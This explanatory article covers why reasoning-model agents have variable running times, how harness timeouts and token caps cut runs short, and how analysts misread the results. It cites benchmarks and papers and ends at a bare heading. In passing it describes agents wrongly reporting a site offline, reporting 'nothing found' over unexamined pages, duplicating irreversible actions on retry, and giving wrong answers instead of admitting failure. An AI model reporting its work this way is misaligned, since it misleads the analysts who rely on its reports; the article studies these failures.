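# Timeouts and variable running times in reasoning-model agents, and how they mislead analysts

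## What is a timeout, and what does it tell an observer?

A timeout occurs when a time limit expires before a result arrives. Programs that call one another over a network have used timeouts for decades, because a caller without one may wait forever. Timeouts have become newly important with AI agents, which do tasks such as fixing software, inspecting suspicious websites and querying databases. An agent can take seconds on one run of a task and many minutes on the next. When the surrounding software stops a run at a fixed limit, the people who use the output, such as security analysts, data analysts and engineers comparing models on a benchmark, can easily mistake what they receive for a finding.

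### The agent's loop

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. Software called the harness sends the model the task and a list of tools. The model writes either an answer or a tool request, such as a shell command, a web request or a database query. The harness runs the requested tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. One model call and the action that follows make up a step. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or the harness stops it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. The harness's time limits are therefore part of what the evaluation measures.

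In Codex CLI, OpenAI's local software agent, a "turn" is the whole interaction from the user's prompt to the final response (Bolin, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, 2026). It can include up to dozens of model calls (*The Codex CLI Agent Loop Explained*, 2026). Other harnesses use "turn" for a single model call, so a limit of 20 turns can mean 20 whole interactions or only 20 model calls.

Before a reasoning model answers or asks for a tool, it writes out intermediate reasoning that an observer may not see, breaking the problem down and trying several approaches. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, calls this text reasoning tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). The amount varies from task to task and from run to run. A user who sees only the answer sees no output while the model reasons. OpenAI suggests that developers who need a quick first response ask the model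 for a short preamble before the deeper reasoning. The user then sees text early but can't tell from it how long the rest will take.

### The limits that can end the work

Several limits can cut an agent off, and different pieces of software enforce them.

| Limit | What it counts | Who usually enforces it | What it can leave behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model call, by time | Clock time from request to reply | The client library inside the harness, or the provider's server | No reply, or part of one |
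| One model call, by tokens | Text the model generates, including reasoning | The provider's server | Reasoning with no answer after it |
| One tool call | Clock time of a command or request | The harness or the tool; a remote service may add its own limit | An action in an unknown state |
| The whole run, by time | Clock time since the run began | The harness | A record that breaks off |
| The whole run, by tokens or cost | Usage summed over all model calls | The harness | A record that breaks off |
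| Steps | Model calls or messages | The harness | An unfinished task, however fast the agent worked |

Inspect, an evaluation harness from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), supports most of these. An example in UK AISI's *Setting Limits* gives each task 15 minutes and each shell command three, so one runaway command cannot use up all the task's time, though five that each run for the full three minutes can. The command limit does not restrict reasoning, which also counts toward the 15 minutes, so a model that reasons for 12 minutes has three left to act. Inspect can separately limit working time, which is clock time minus the time spent waiting for rate limits, retries or shared resources.

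Limits that look alike can have different effects. Inspect counts messages and turns separately, and a turn is one model call. If a conversation opens with two messages and each step adds one from the model and one from a tool, a limit of 30 messages stops the agent after about 14 steps, while a limit of 30 turns allows 30 steps. Limits can also take effect at different times, since Inspect checks token totals at each model call, whereas a clock limit can cancel work partway through a step.

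A token cap on a single call can act much like a timeout, even though no clock is involved. *Silent failure when hitting max_output_tokens limit in Responses API*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes what happened when a developer moved a chat application to a new interface and tested it on a prompt that needed complex reasoning. The application received events about the reasoning but never any answer text. The stalled responses always came to exactly 2,048 output tokens, a default cap, and reasoning had used a large part of it. This is one developer's account, but the mechanism follows from how such caps work, since reasoning and answer share one allowance and the reasoning comes first.

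An expired limit also doesn't always carry the same label. According to Google Cloud's *Bigtable Status Codes*, a reference page for a database service, an operation that overruns its deadline may return either CANCELLED or DEADLINE_EXCEEDED, depending on whether the client library or the server cancelled it. A log search for only one code will miss the cases recorded under the other.

### Three possible states behind one timeout

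Suppose an agent asks a remote service to create a support ticket, and the harness waits 60 seconds without receiving a reply. The timeout shows only that no result reached the caller in that time. The request may have been lost or have failed on arrival, so the work never started. The service may still be working on it. Or the service may have created the ticket, but its reply was lost or arrived too late.

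*RetryBench* (2026) tests how language models recover from such ambiguous timeouts. A second request completes the task if the work never started, but creates a duplicate if the work is still in progress or already finished. A lookup that finds no ticket may not resolve the ambiguity, because the ticket may not exist, may not exist yet, or may exist without appearing in the lookup. A retry is safe if a separate, authoritative check rules out both an existing ticket and one still to come, or if the request was sent with an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the service recognize a repeat and avoid acting twice. The test records the model's choice once and replays it in each hidden state that fits the visible evidence, so that a retry that happened to work is not mistaken for one that the evidence justified.

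These problems predate language models. Birrell and Nelson's *Implementing Remote Procedure Calls* (1984) describes a system at Xerox that let a program on one machine run a procedure on another. The system guaranteed that if a call returned, the procedure had run exactly once. If the call failed, the procedure had run once or not at all, and the system did not tell the user which, or whether the server or the network was at fault. The same ambiguity exists in gRPC, a widely used framework for remote calls. According to gRPC's *Status Codes*, the error for an expired deadline can appear even though the operation succeeded, for instance because the reply was late. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) lists this case, which it calls "Timeout-After-Dispatch", among four failure modes of tools.

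The same list includes partial success, in which an action with several parts stops in the middle. One of the simulated tools in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), a study of duplicate actions by agents, inserts database rows one at a time, and the rows inserted before a failure stay in place. Such an action can end anywhere between "never started" and "finished".

Retrying after a timeout can run the same request more than once, though programmers have long been tempted to treat a timeout as a failure and try again. In *A Note on Distributed Computing*, Waldo, Wyant and colleagues (1994) imagine an application that puts work requests in a queue and keeps crashing on timeouts. Its programmer makes it retry until it succeeds. The crashes almost stop, but some requests now run two or more times. The queue cannot remove the duplicates because the interface gives requests no identifiers.

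### Slow or dead

Waiting longer settles some of these cases. Researchers in distributed computing have determined, under stated assumptions, whether waiting could settle all of them.

*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) studies processes (running programs) that exchange messages and have to agree on one value, 0 or 1. Its model sets no limit on how long a message or a computation may take. The processes have no synchronized clocks, so they can't use timeouts, and they have no way to detect a crash. No process can therefore tell whether another has died or is only running very slowly. From this premise, the paper proves that any protocol that never produces conflicting decisions has some possible run in which it never reaches a decision, even if no more than one process fails.

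The proof begins with a starting state from which the group could decide on either value. It then shows that, for any message waiting for delivery, some order of events delivers it and still leaves both outcomes possible. Repeating this step forever gives a run in which every message to a working process eventually arrives but the group never decides. Fischer and colleagues did not conclude from this that agreement is hopeless in practice, and called for models with more realistic timing assumptions and for less strict requirements, such as termination with probability 1.

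Chandra and Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), addressed the problem by allowing the system to guess. A failure detector is a component that lists the processes it currently suspects of having crashed, and it may be wrong. They describe detectors by two properties. Completeness means that the detector eventually suspects every process that crashes, and accuracy limits how often it suspects one that has not. A common implementation uses timeouts. Each process regularly sends a message to show that it is alive, and the detector adds a process to the list if its message does not arrive in time. If the message arrives later, the detector removes the process from the list and allows it more time in future. If delays have no bound at all, the detector can keep making mistakes forever. In many practical systems, the longer time limits eventually stop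 the false alarms, at least for long enough to complete the task.

This work is useful for agents because it treats a timeout as a suspicion that later evidence can overturn. Chandra and Toueg also require that a false suspicion do no lasting damage. An algorithm built on a bad detector may fail to finish, but it must not produce a wrong result. Many agent harnesses work more like Isis, an older system Chandra and Toueg mention, which forced a wrongly suspected process to crash and so made the suspicion true. If a harness kills a run at 15 minutes, the run is certainly over, but an observer still doesn't know what it would have produced with more time. Killing the run also doesn't recall a request already sent to a remote service.

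Much agent work takes place under easier conditions than the theoretical model assumes. Waldo and colleagues note that on a single machine the operating system can detect that a component has failed, whereas across a network a broken link is indistinguishable from a broken computer behind it. A harness that runs a shell command in its own sandbox can check whether the process still exists, but it can't do this for a process on a remote website. Even a reliable signal that a machine is running doesn't show that the work is progressing. The Xerox system sent periodic probes during long calls and waited as long as the other machine acknowledged them, but Birrell and Nelson made clear that the probes could not detect a procedure that was stuck while its machine still responded. The reasoning events in the forum case were similarly limited, since they arrived but no answer followed.

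A timeout is weaker evidence of a dead call when the running times of healthy calls vary widely. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 calls die without a reply. If one in 1,000 of the healthy calls runs past the limit, about 110 calls time out, and roughly 91% of those are dead. With the same limit and the same number of dead calls, if one in 20 of the healthy calls runs past the limit, about 595 time out, and only 17% of those are dead. An agent whose model sometimes reasons for a long time resembles the second case, so a rule such as "no answer in 60 seconds means that it is broken" will be wrong most of the time.

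### Where the errors arise

A missed interaction can happen without any time limit expiring. For example, suppose an agent is examining a suspicious link for a security analyst, and the page shows a fake login form for 20 seconds and then removes it. If the model is still reasoning during those 20 seconds, the agent misses the form, and there may be no error message.

On another run, the agent requests the page, the request times out, and the agent writes that the site is offline. The agent had the relevant fact, that no reply came within the limit, but misread it. The site may have been slow, or the network may have failed.

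An analyst can also misread a record in which the agent made no mistake. For example, the harness stops the agent at 15 minutes, the record up to that point is accurate and contains nothing malicious, and the analyst marks the link as harmless. Anthropic draws a related distinction between the transcript, which is the full record of an attempt, and the outcome, which is the state of the world afterwards. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Analysts should be similarly cautious about what a record leaves out when it ends early.

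### "Not reached" and "not observed"

Much of the confusion comes from reports that use one phrase for both "not reached", where the agent never got to look, and "not observed", where it looked and found nothing. Only the second is evidence about the thing in question, and its strength depends on whether the look could have revealed it. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, posts on one simulated social platform take up to three minutes to appear in the listing, so finding no post after one minute is weak evidence that it doesn't exist. The study's reliability rules require the agent to wait out such documented delays before concluding that something does not exist. They also require it to refer the matter to a person or report the operation as uncertain before repeating an irreversible action whose first attempt it cannot check.

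Suppose the security agent has ten pages to examine and times out after the fourth. An accurate report would state that the agent found no login form on pages one to four and did not reach pages five to ten. "No login form found" is also true, but a reader who sees only that sentence cannot tell that six pages were not examined.

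## Why does the same task take a different time on every run?

With the same model, instructions and time limit, an agent may get through four of ten pages on one run and all ten on the next. The load on the provider's servers changes between runs, websites respond faster or slower, and the model writes a different amount of text before it acts. These times add up, so a delay in any one of them can push a run over its limit.

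### Run time as a sum

For an agent that works through its steps one after another, the run time *T* is

*T* = Σ (*Q* + *P* + *N* × *s* + *U* + *R*), summed over every step of the run.

*Q* is the time the model call spends in the provider's queue, and *P* is the time the server takes to process the prompt. *N* is the number of tokens the model generates, including reasoning, and *s* is the number of seconds each token takes. *U* is the time the tool takes, or the time of the slowest tool if the harness runs several at once. *R* is the time the harness spends on failed attempts and the pauses before retries. All of these can differ from step to step. The number of steps also varies, since an agent looking for a bug may find it in the third file or the thirtieth.

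Suppose a task takes ten steps and the harness allows 300 seconds. If each step takes 25 seconds, the run takes 250 seconds and passes. On another run, nine steps again take 25 seconds each, but in the other step the model writes 12,000 tokens at 50 tokens a second, which takes 240 seconds, and then makes a 5-second tool call. That run needs 225 + 245 = 470 seconds, so the harness stops it even though nothing malfunctioned.

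The record the harness leaves depends on when the long step occurs. An agent that takes the long step first has completed three steps when the time limit expires, while one that takes it last has completed nine. An analyst comparing the two records might conclude that one agent was far more capable than the other, even though both needed the same time.

### Time on the provider's servers

Providers process many users' requests together in batches to use the hardware more efficiently. A new request can often join a batch that is already running, but if the server is full, it has to wait, and a long request can hold up shorter ones behind it. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) calls this head-of-line blocking and proposes a scheduler that gives lower priority to requests with a high risk of running long. An agent's waiting time therefore depends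 partly on how much text the model generates for other users.

The load also follows the working day. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 3.54 billion requests to 12 models on Alibaba Cloud over four months. Requests peaked in the afternoon and dropped sharply in the early morning. An agent tested at 3 p.m. may therefore run under a heavier load than one tested at 5 a.m., and benchmark scores may shift with the hour. The study left out completion times because they depend on how a provider runs its system, so it doesn't show how much longer an afternoon request takes.

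Load can slow generation as well as lengthen the wait before it. A server first processes the whole prompt and then generates the output one token at a time. Xiang and colleagues note that these two kinds of work can interfere with each other when they share machines. A slowdown adds the most time to long steps, because it applies to every token. If generation drops from 50 tokens a second to 30, a 500-token step takes about 17 seconds instead of 10, while the 12,000-token step takes 400 seconds instead of 240.

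Prompt processing adds a smaller and more predictable amount. Epoch AI measured the time from sending a request to receiving the first text, with reasoning switched off. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, the fitted time was about 1.3 seconds with a prompt of 50,000 tokens and 17.4 seconds with 850,000. An agent's prompt grows at every step, so a huge log file opened early stays in the prompt for every later step. Servers can avoid much of the repeated work by storing the results for text they have already processed. Epoch AI designed its prompts to prevent this for all but roughly the first 2,000 tokens, so its figures are closer to a worst case for an agent whose prompt mostly repeats.

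Measured times varied even when the prompt length was fixed, with a scatter around the fitted curve of about 0.3 seconds for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 1.5 seconds for Claude Opus 5. Epoch AI's working hypothesis is that much of this scatter comes from queueing and from how providers route requests between machines. Scatter of this size would rarely decide whether a run meets a 300-second limit, but a long queue at a busy hour or a long stretch of reasoning could.

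### How much the model writes

Xiang and colleagues also examined 14 million requests sent to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 over one week. Its outputs were much longer and more variable than those of the non-reasoning models, and the reasoning was on average up to four times as long as the answer. At 50 tokens a second, 2,000 tokens of reasoning followed by a 500-token answer take 50 seconds, and the user sees no answer for the first 40 seconds.

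The ratio of reasoning to answer clustered around two values, so a single average describes neither cluster well. Xiang and colleagues attribute the clusters to two patterns of work, in which the model reasons its way to either a fuller answer or a more concise one.

These figures pool requests from almost 26,000 clients, so part of the spread reflects different questions. *Scheduling LLM Inference* measured the spread for identical questions by generating 100 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations. On average across the prompts, the 90th percentile of response length was 4.6 times the median, and the 99th percentile was 10.8 times the median. The longest tenth of the responses contained about 36% of all the text. At a constant generation speed, if the median response to such a prompt takes 10 seconds, one in a hundred takes more than 100 seconds.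 These were ordinary chat prompts, so the exact ratios may not carry over to a reasoning model working on an agent's task.

#### Why the tail is long

The same paper offers a mathematical explanation. A model stops when it generates an end marker. Suppose that in a given response, each token has a chance *p* of being this marker. The chance that the response is still going after *n* tokens is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−*pn*). If every response had the same *p*, very long responses would be extremely rare. With an average length of 1,000 tokens, only about one response in 22,000 would exceed 10,000 tokens.

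But *p* differs between paths, and the paths with a very small *p* produce almost all the longest responses. The paper assumes that the density of paths near *p* = 0 behaves like *c* × *p*^(α−1), where *c* and α are positive constants. A smaller α means that relatively more paths have almost no tendency to stop. Averaging e^(−*pn*) over all the paths then gives, for large *n*,

P(length > *n*) ≈ *c* × Γ(α) / *n*^α,

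where Γ(α) is a fixed number for any given α. This is a power law, which falls much more slowly than an exponential curve.

The difference matters when choosing a time limit. Suppose a limit cuts off 5% of calls and generation takes nearly all of their time. If lengths follow an exponential distribution, doubling the limit reduces the share cut off to 0.25%. If they follow a power law, the share falls only to 1.25% with α = 2 and to 2.5% with α = 1.

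If call lengths are exponentially distributed, the time a call has already taken doesn't help predict how much longer it will run. Under a power law, the longer a call has run, the longer it is likely to keep running. With α = 1, half of the calls still running after four minutes will run for at least another four. With α = 2, a quarter will.

The result depends on the assumption about very small values of *p*. If every path had at least some minimum chance of stopping, the tail would eventually become exponential. To support the assumption, the paper gives the example of a model writing a structured data object, which has almost no chance of stopping until it writes the closing brace. This shows that the chance can be very low for a while, but the formula needs paths on which it stays low. In practice the token cap ends such paths, so the power law describes how long the model would have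 kept writing without the cap.

The measurements support a heavy tail more clearly than they support this formula. An exponential curve passed a standard test of fit for only 10.7% of the prompts, while a log-t distribution, the best of the curves tested, passed for 93.1%. A log-t distribution has an even heavier tail than a power law, so the best fit does not quite match the theorem, and 100 responses per prompt are too few to determine the shape of the far end of the tail.

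ServeGen provides some evidence against a heavy tail in non-reasoning models. Across the non-reasoning workloads, with one obvious exception, Xiang and colleagues found that exponential curves fit output lengths remarkably well. For DeepSeek-R1, however, they found that reasoning lengths were distributed more like the lengths of users' prompts, which have a heavy tail, than like the lengths of ordinary output. The case for a heavy tail is therefore stronger for reasoning models than for language models in general.

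#### Why models keep going

Much of a model's long reasoning may be unnecessary for reaching the answer. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) collected correct solutions to school and competition mathematics problems from four reasoning models. They cut each solution off after each successive step and forced the model to answer immediately. On average, the models could do without the last 61% to 93% of their steps, depending on the model and the problem set. In six of the eight combinations of model and problem set, at least half of the solutions needed only the first step.

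When a different, non-reasoning model had to answer from the same partial solutions, the removable share fell to between 31% and 60%, so some of the apparent redundancy reflects what the original model could already work out by itself. The study also covers only correct solutions, and the researchers could identify the unnecessary steps only because they knew the right answer. A model partway through a problem doesn't know the answer, so further checking may be reasonable. Still, if most of the text is optional, the problem only loosely determines its length, and that length can vary widely between runs.

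Zhai and colleagues trace the behavior to training. Developers commonly train reasoning models by rewarding correct answers, and the reward is the same whether the model wrote 100 words or 10,000. Another round of checking may catch a mistake and carries no penalty, so the model has no incentive to stop. They prove that under such a reward no finite average stopping time is optimal, and suggest subtracting a small penalty from the reward for each step. The proof shows what the reward encourages, but it can't be used to predict how long a particular model will reason about a particular problem.

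The incentive does the most harm when the model can't solve the problem at all. *Knowing When to Quit* (Guan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on Countdown puzzles, which require combining three to eight numbers arithmetically to reach a target. Without special instructions, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave up in less than 1% of cases and the other four never gave up, even as error rates rose. Telling the models to admit defeat when appropriate helped some of them, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b still never gave up.

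Guan and colleagues sorted the failed attempts into three types:

- Between 57% and 68%, depending on the difficulty, ended in a plausible argument with an error in it.
- Between 30% and 40% kept proposing new combinations without recognizing that they were getting nowhere.
- The rest repeated the same steps in a loop. Their share fell from 13% on the easiest puzzles to 2% on the hardest.

True loops were therefore the least common failure. A harness that detects only repeated text would miss the much larger group of attempts that keep producing new text without making progress. The power-law argument requires some paths with a very small chance of stopping, and both loops and these attempts are plausible examples.

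A run also takes longer when the model keeps trying to solve a problem instead of refusing it. When Qwen3-32B, a model from Alibaba, attempted puzzles that it usually got wrong, it used two to three times as many tokens as when it refused, and the lengths had a long tail. Wrong answers may therefore be more common among long runs, which makes it harder to decide how to score runs that time out.

Training can change this behavior. Guan and colleagues retrained two smaller Qwen3 models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, and added examples in which failed attempts ended in a refusal. Among the puzzles the models did not solve, the share on which they gave a wrong answer instead of refusing fell from 65.5% to 7% for one model and from 78.6% to 1% for the other. The experiments used self-contained puzzles, whereas an agent with tools may receive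 an error message that prompts it to change course, though it may also find more things to try.

### Why temperature 0 doesn't make runs identical

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At temperature 0, the model always takes the token with the highest score, so identical prompts should produce identical text of identical length, but in practice they often don't.

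One reason is rounding in computer arithmetic. Computers store most numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of an addition can affect the result. In the standard format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A language model adds up a huge number of such values to score each possible next token. The server may divide these sums differently depending on how many requests are in the batch, so the same prompt can produce slightly different scores when other people's requests change the batch size.

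Usually the difference is too small to matter, but if the two most likely tokens are almost tied, it can change which one ranks first. One run might then continue with "So" and give its answer, while the other continues with "Wait" and begins another round of checking. Each token becomes part of the context for the next, so the two texts can keep diverging.

Runs are more likely to diverge when the reasoning is long. Suppose one token in 10,000 is close enough to a tie for rounding to change which token is chosen. A 200-token answer then has about a 2% chance of diverging, while 12,000 tokens of reasoning have about a 70% chance.

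Engineers can prevent this with batch-invariant inference, in which the server adds the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This is generally somewhat slower, and an agent's runs can still differ for other reasons. For example, if a search returns different results or a command prints the current time, the model receives a different prompt at the next step and may produce a different output.

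*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) measured how much repeated runs differ across 12 models and ten reasoning strategies, such as asking for one answer or searching through many partial ones. It compared the strategies on a single model, GPT-4.1 Nano, and compared the models using the same direct prompts, running each strategy and each model 30 times on each of six sets of tasks. On a set of questions that require facts from several documents, the best strategy beat its nearest competitor in only 77% of head-to-head comparisons between runs. Someone who ran each strategy once would have had almost a one-in-four chance of not seeing the better one come out ahead.

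They then varied the temperature. The scores were about as spread out at 0 as at 0.7, and in several cases more so, though the spread should have shrunk at 0 if random token choices caused most of it. This shows that setting the temperature to 0 isn't enough to make runs repeatable, but it doesn't establish that rounding is the cause. Potatmitis and colleagues list several possible explanations that they did not test, including batching, differences in the provider's infrastructure, and random choices made by the strategies themselves.

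The study recorded scores and costs but not running times. Cost depends largely on the number of tokens, so it is a rough guide to generation time, but it doesn't reflect time spent in queues or waiting for slow tools. In a separate test of three models, raising the reasoning-effort setting steadily increased the number of output tokens but did not reliably improve scores or make them more consistent. A developer who raises that setting as a precaution may therefore get more timeouts and little benefit.

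### Tools and retries

When an agent searches the web, the search may take longer than the model. In *Demystifying Delays in Reasoning*, Qi, Abhyankar and Zhang timed the stages of three systems that answer research questions: OpenAI's o3, GPT-5, and an agent built with LangChain, a software toolkit. Web search took an average of 73% of the total time for GPT-5 and 50% for the LangChain agent, and as much as 91% in some cases. The study used only ten tasks, so the averages are rough, but they are large enough to show that search can take most of a run's time.

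Writing the final answer, however, used most of the tokens, so token counts are a poor guide to where the time went in these systems. If search takes 73% of a run, a model that works twice as fast shortens the run by only about 13%. When Qi and colleagues set GPT-5 to write less, it likewise became only about 10% faster, and its accuracy fell by 16.5%.

Running searches in parallel usually saves time, but the step can't finish until the slowest search does. If each search has a 5% chance of being slow, and the searches are independent, a step that waits for ten of them has about a 40% chance of including at least one slow search. A harness can avoid some of this delay by continuing with the results that have arrived, provided it records which searches are missing.

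Retries can add more time than the original work takes. Suppose the harness times out each model call after 60 seconds and waits 2, 4, and then 8 seconds between attempts. If three attempts time out and the fourth succeeds, the agent has lost 194 seconds before the successful attempt begins. A limit on clock time includes these delays, but a limit on working time, as in UK AISI's Inspect, can exclude them.

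Whether a retry helps depends on why the first attempt was slow. If the model happened to reason for an unusually long time, a retry may be much shorter. If the problem is too hard for the model, the retry will probably be long too, and it normally restarts the reasoning from the beginning.

### A measured spread

In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built to detect malicious "skills", which are packages of instructions and code that add abilities to an agent. In one part of the system, a group of language-model agents examines the evidence and decides whether a skill is malicious. They timed this part on 140 skills with different amounts of evidence.

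| Evidence given to the agents | Median | 95th percentile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of the skill only | 320 s | 703 s | 2.2 |
| Contents, plus results of automated code checks and a test run | 109 s | 434 s | 4.0 |

The agents finished sooner when they had more evidence, perhaps because the system stops early if it finds a clear sign of malicious behavior. These times exclude the time spent gathering the evidence, so they don't show that the whole process was faster. The slowest cases were also further from the median in relative terms. An analyst who knew only that a typical case took under two minutes might not expect one in twenty to take more than seven.

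Truong-Le and colleagues applied a 300-second limit to the test run of each skill but not to this stage. The same limit here would have cut off more than half of the cases in the first row and between 5% and 10% of those in the second. Each row covers 140 skills examined once each, so the spread combines differences between skills with differences between runs. The researchers note that they did not test how much the results would vary if they repeated the analysis.

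### From one slow step to a failed run

A small risk at each step becomes a large one over a long run. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of taking so long that the whole run fails. A 50-step run then fails with probability 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39.5%, compared with 9.6% for 10 steps and 63% for 100. An agent can therefore look reliable on short tasks and time out often on long ones, even if it handles each step equally well.

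This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, which is unlikely on shared servers. An overloaded server slows many steps of the same run, along with other runs in progress at the time. A difficult task can also slow several steps in a row by leading to long reasoning at each one.

Suppose one run in ten takes place during a busy period, when each step has a 9.1% chance of a fatal delay, and that the chance is 0.1% at other times. The average is still 1% per step. A 50-step run fails about 99% of the time during the busy period and about 5% of the time otherwise. Overall, about 14% of runs fail, compared with 39.5% if every step had an independent 1% chance of a fatal delay.

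The failures are fewer, but they cluster. About 70% of them fall in the busy period, and an agent that retries immediately after one of these will almost certainly fail again. An evaluator who sees five timeouts in a row one afternoon may count them as five separate signs that the agent cannot do the task, when a single overloaded server caused them all.

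## How does slow reasoning make an agent miss an interaction?

The delays described in the previous section can spoil a run even when it stays well within its time limit. In the earlier example, a fake login form disappears while the model is reasoning. The model works from what the harness sent at the start of the call, so a decision that was right then can be wrong by the time the action takes effect.

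Ordinary tests rarely reveal that slow reasoning makes an agent miss an interaction. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gaia2* that in most agent benchmarks the environment changes only when the agent acts. A model that reasons for ten minutes therefore finds the same environment as one that reasons for ten seconds. To measure the effect of slow reasoning, researchers have built tests in which the environment can change while the model reasons.

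### A simulated phone with a running clock

In Gaia2, agents operate a simulated smartphone with 12 apps, including email, a calendar and cab booking. It runs on a simulation platform from Meta, described in *ARE* (2025). If a model takes 40 seconds to choose an action, the simulated clock moves forward 40 seconds, and any message due in that period arrives. The harness adds new notifications to the model's context only before the next model call, so a reply that arrives halfway through the reasoning can't affect the action the model is choosing. The agent can check the time with a tool, but only between stretches of reasoning.

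A group of 160 scenarios, called Time, tests whether agents act at the right moment. Each scenario lasts up to five minutes. In one, the user tells the agent to ask the colleagues the user is meeting that day who will order the cab. If nobody replies within three minutes, the agent must order it. A checking program compares what the agent sent, booked or changed with a solution written by human annotators. Each timed action must fall within a tolerance window around the correct time, so the agent also fails if it orders the cab much too early. A fast agent can avoid this by calling a tool that waits, but a slow agent has no way to make up lost time.

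By default, the simulator pauses its clock during each model call, then moves it forward by the measured generation time. This keeps time lost to repeated server errors out of the score. In "instant" mode, every action takes one simulated second, however long the model took.

The table shows default-mode scores on the Time scenarios and on Execution, a group of tasks that require many actions but have no such timing demands.

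| Model | Execution (%) | Time, default mode (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 31.9 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 52.7 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 69.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.9 | 8.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, thinking | 62.1 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2 | 7.3 |
| GPT-4o | 8.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 22.7 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 28.1 | 0.0 |
| Kimi-K2 | 34.2 | 0.8 |
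| Grok-4 | 8.8 | 0.0 |

Three other models scored between 0.4% and 1.2% on Time. In instant mode every model improved, and the reasoning models improved most. GPT-5 with high reasoning went from 0% to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet from 8.1% to 26.7%. Only the time counted for generation differed between the two modes. GPT-5 could therefore work out what to do in about a third of the scenarios, but in the default mode it was too slow to complete any of them. An evaluator who saw only the default scores would conclude that Sonnet was better at these tasks, even though GPT-5 scored higher in instant mode.

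The trade-off also appears within a single model. As GPT-5's reasoning effort rose from minimal to high, its Execution score more than doubled and its Time score fell to zero. But extra reasoning doesn't always make an agent slower overall. Claude 4 Sonnet scored about the same on Time with and without thinking, and Froger and colleagues found that the thinking versions of Claude and Qwen wrote more at each step but needed fewer steps.

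Even in instant mode, GPT-5 failed about two-thirds of the Time scenarios, so slowness explains only part of the difficulty. Some failures came from ordinary mistakes. Others were hard to avoid because some scenarios require several actions at almost the same moment, and this harness allows only one tool call per step. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

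### Four moments in one action

Agents that control a screen face shorter deadlines. Such an agent receives a screenshot and returns a click or some text to type. The obvious way to measure its speed is the time from screenshot to click, but Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, argue that this figure hides the reason for a failure. They record four events instead:

- **Environment change (E):** something relevant to the task changes on the screen.
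- **Observation (O):** a screenshot becomes available to the agent.
- **Decision (D):** the action becomes final, and the agent can no longer revise it.
- **Action receipt (A):** the application receives the click or text.

Two of the paper's test runs show why the order of events matters. In both, the agent had to click a notification before it disappeared, but the click arrived 400 milliseconds after the observation, which was too late.

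In the first run, the order was O, D, E, A. The notification was still on the screen when the decision became final, but it vanished before the click arrived. Newer screenshots wouldn't have helped, because the agent could no longer change its decision. Only delivering the click faster could have prevented the miss.

In the second run, the order was O, E, D, A. The notification vanished before the agent finalized its decision, but the agent's latest screenshot still showed it. Here a newer screenshot would have shown the change in time for the agent to reconsider. That could have prevented a useless click, though it couldn't have brought the notification back.

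An agent can also fail because something appears and disappears between two screenshots, or because it uses an old screenshot when a newer one is available. All these failures can have the same measured latency, so an engineer who looks only at latency may fix the wrong part of the system.

#### Right decision, wrong place

Chen and Wang ran five small tasks under three conditions to separate timing from ability. In Paused, the interface stayed the same while the model reasoned, and in Live, it kept changing. In Replay, the agent received the same changing screenshots as in Live, but an action that was right for the first screenshot still counted as correct. If an agent succeeds in Replay but fails in Live, its action came too late for the task, and the changing screenshots did not confuse it.

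The model Qwen3.8-27B clicked the disappearing notification in every Paused and Replay trial but in none of the Live trials, because it needed 5.3 seconds and the notification lasted only 4. Its success rate also fell from 100% to 0% on a second task, which was to click a balloon drifting at 8 pixels per second. Its clicks arrived before the deadline, but they landed where the balloon had been.

Chen and Wang then kept the model call and the click's arrival time the same, and changed only the screenshot that supplied the balloon's position. At 4 pixels per second and above, every click that used the first screenshot missed and every click that used the latest one hit. The agent was slow in both cases, but its slowness caused a miss only when the balloon's position wasn't updated to correct for the delay.

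Restarting the reasoning from a newer screenshot often made results worse, even though it seems a natural correction. The table gives successes out of 100 trials with the same model.

| What changed on the screen | Keep the original action | Restart the reasoning | Update only the position or code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon drifts at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon drifts at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
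| Balloon jumps once, then stays still | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Login code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |

Restarting more than doubled the response time, adding as much as 6.1 seconds. Restarting worked when the screen changed once and then settled. When the balloon kept drifting, the delay caused even clicks that would otherwise have hit to miss. Updating the coordinates took about a thousandth of a second.

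However, the quick update works only while the intended action is still the right one. In another task, a simulated trading signal switched from "buy" to "sell" while the agent was deciding, and updating the coordinates could not fix that. Chen and Wang also wrote the updates specifically for each task, so the perfect scores show what fresh information can achieve under good conditions. A general-purpose agent would probably do worse.

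### Screenshots taken too early or used too late

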